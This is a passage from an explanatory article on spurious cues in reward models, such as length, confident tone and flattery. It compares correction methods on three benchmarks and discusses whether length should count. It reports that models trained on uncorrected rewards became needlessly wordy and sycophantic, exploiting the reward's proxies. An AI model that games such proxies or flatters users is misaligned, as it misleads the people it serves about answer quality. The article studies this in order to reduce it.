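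They tested five reward models on three benchmarks. RM-Bench Hard pairs plain correct answers with more elaborate incorrect ones. Arena-StyleConflict consists of real Arena votes. JudgeBiasBench covers seven biases, such as length and flattery. The comparison included two methods that retrain a reward model on extra pairs. RRM makes these pairs from the existing data, and the other method uses pairs built to change one attribute.

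| Average accuracy | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Retrained on pairs that change one attribute | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| Retrained with RRM | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The Arena result is the hardest to interpret, although it looks the most impressive. Liu and colleagues kept only votes in which people preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. A program that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. For one reward model, the method set λ to 1.5 for length on this benchmark, which on its own would make the score favour shorter answers. That suits the benchmark, but it has no pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, so it can't show how much accuracy the edit loses on such pairs.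 The two-point limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but it applies only to ordinary preferences as a whole, so a correction could fail badly on a small group of prompts that need long answers and still stay within the limit.

Liu and colleagues also trained language models against the original and edited rewards. Training Qwen3-4B on the original reward lengthened its answers from 274 to 331 words and raised the share that another model judged needlessly wordy from 53% to 74%. With the edited reward, answers averaged 285 words and 58% were judged needlessly wordy. Their quality was 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29 with the original reward. The edit also made Llama-3.2-3B's answers less wordy, and their quality was almost the same (4.01 with the edited reward and 4.02 with the original).

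Sycophancy also fell in both cases, from 8% to 4% and from 11% to 3%, but with 100 test prompts each drop amounts to only a few answers. The judge also rated every answer for unsupported confidence, but the published results don't include those ratings. They would have been the most useful to report, because confidence is the cue that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

### Collecting pairs in which cues vary independently

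A more direct remedy is to change the data so that we can tell from the labels which cue matters. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, only 200 could be used to distinguish an annotator who checks facts from one who judges by tone. If confidence and accuracy had varied independently, about 500 pairs could have been used this way.

A developer could collect such data by writing each answer in four versions, as in the Eiffel Tower example, and asking annotators to compare them. Adding a long and a short form of each would make eight. If every combination is equally common, a reward model can estimate each cue's effect separately with less data than it would need if the cues were correlated. It can also learn whether one cue changes the effect of another, as when a confident tone makes an error harder to notice.

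Collecting only pairs in which the cues conflict would be a mistake. If the confident answer is always the less accurate one, an annotator who likes accuracy gives the same labels as one who dislikes confidence. Arena-StyleConflict has this problem if developers use it to train a reward model and not just to test one.

The second row of the table above is the closest available evidence on training with designed pairs. Adding these pairs to the ordinary data improved average accuracy by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points on the three benchmarks, less than RRM or BiasReducer did. One of the five reward models lost 0.8 points of accuracy on RM-Bench Hard and 2.5 on Arena-StyleConflict. These results are only a rough guide to what a full design could achieve, because the pairs targeted one attribute at a time and the reward models had already finished their original training.

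Designed pairs also take more work than ordinary ones because someone has to write the versions. A rewrite meant to change one cue often changes others. Reusing existing data takes less work, since reversing 1,000 Arena labels was enough to change how a reward model treated unsafe requests. But changing existing data can also have side effects. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the Skywork pairs to make a reward model rely less on style, the model became much worse at recognising that some alarming requests were harmless.

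Even a perfectly balanced set of pairs covers only the kinds of answers its designers thought of. In the example with three kinds of answer, a developer who compared versions of 100 and 300 words would correctly find that people prefer the longer one but learn nothing about padding at 700 words. Developers therefore also need to collect comparisons of the trained model's answers, where the new failures appear.

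### Should length count at all?

All these remedies assume that someone can say which cues should not count, but whether length should count is disputed. Many corrections treat any link between length and reward as a bias, and the one that subtracts a typical score for each length explicitly assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length.

Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence against that assumption. In 2025, Bu and colleagues tested two ways of making rewards independent of length, by balancing the training data and by giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both reduced the correlation between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Also in 2025, Hu and colleagues found that part of the link between length and reward reflects how much information an answer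 contains. This fits the experiments on people. Participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually rejected padding, but the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often chose a longer version of weaker work.

Lamparth and colleagues define a cue as spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed cues are fixed. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on what else is on the list. Length may well count as spurious if the list includes completeness, but not if the list omits it, because length then serves as a proxy for completeness. Two researchers who agree on what makes an answer good could therefore disagree about whether length is spurious because they use different lists.

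Removing length from a reward can do harm even if everyone agrees that length is spurious. In the example with length, confidence and accuracy, users cared only about accuracy, yet accuracy improved less after the reward stopped scoring length. Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing for this by applying the correction at several strengths between none and full, and measuring true quality after optimisation each time. If a partial correction beats no correction, the full one was too strong, but if no strength helps, the correction has removed something useful.

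Changing the shape of the reward may work better than changing its strength. In the example with brief, thorough and padded answers, training with β = 1 lowered average quality from 6.45 to 5.34. Removing length from that reward leaves it with nothing to score, so quality stays at 6.45. But if the reward counts length only up to 300 words, 86% of the trained model's answers are thorough, fewer than 2% are padded, and average quality rises to 7.55.

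A real developer would have to find the right limit, which would vary by prompt. Three hundred words may be plenty for a recipe question but far too few for a contract draft. A reward model can learn this difference only if its training data include long and short answers to both kinds of request, labelled by people who read far enough to notice what the extra words added.
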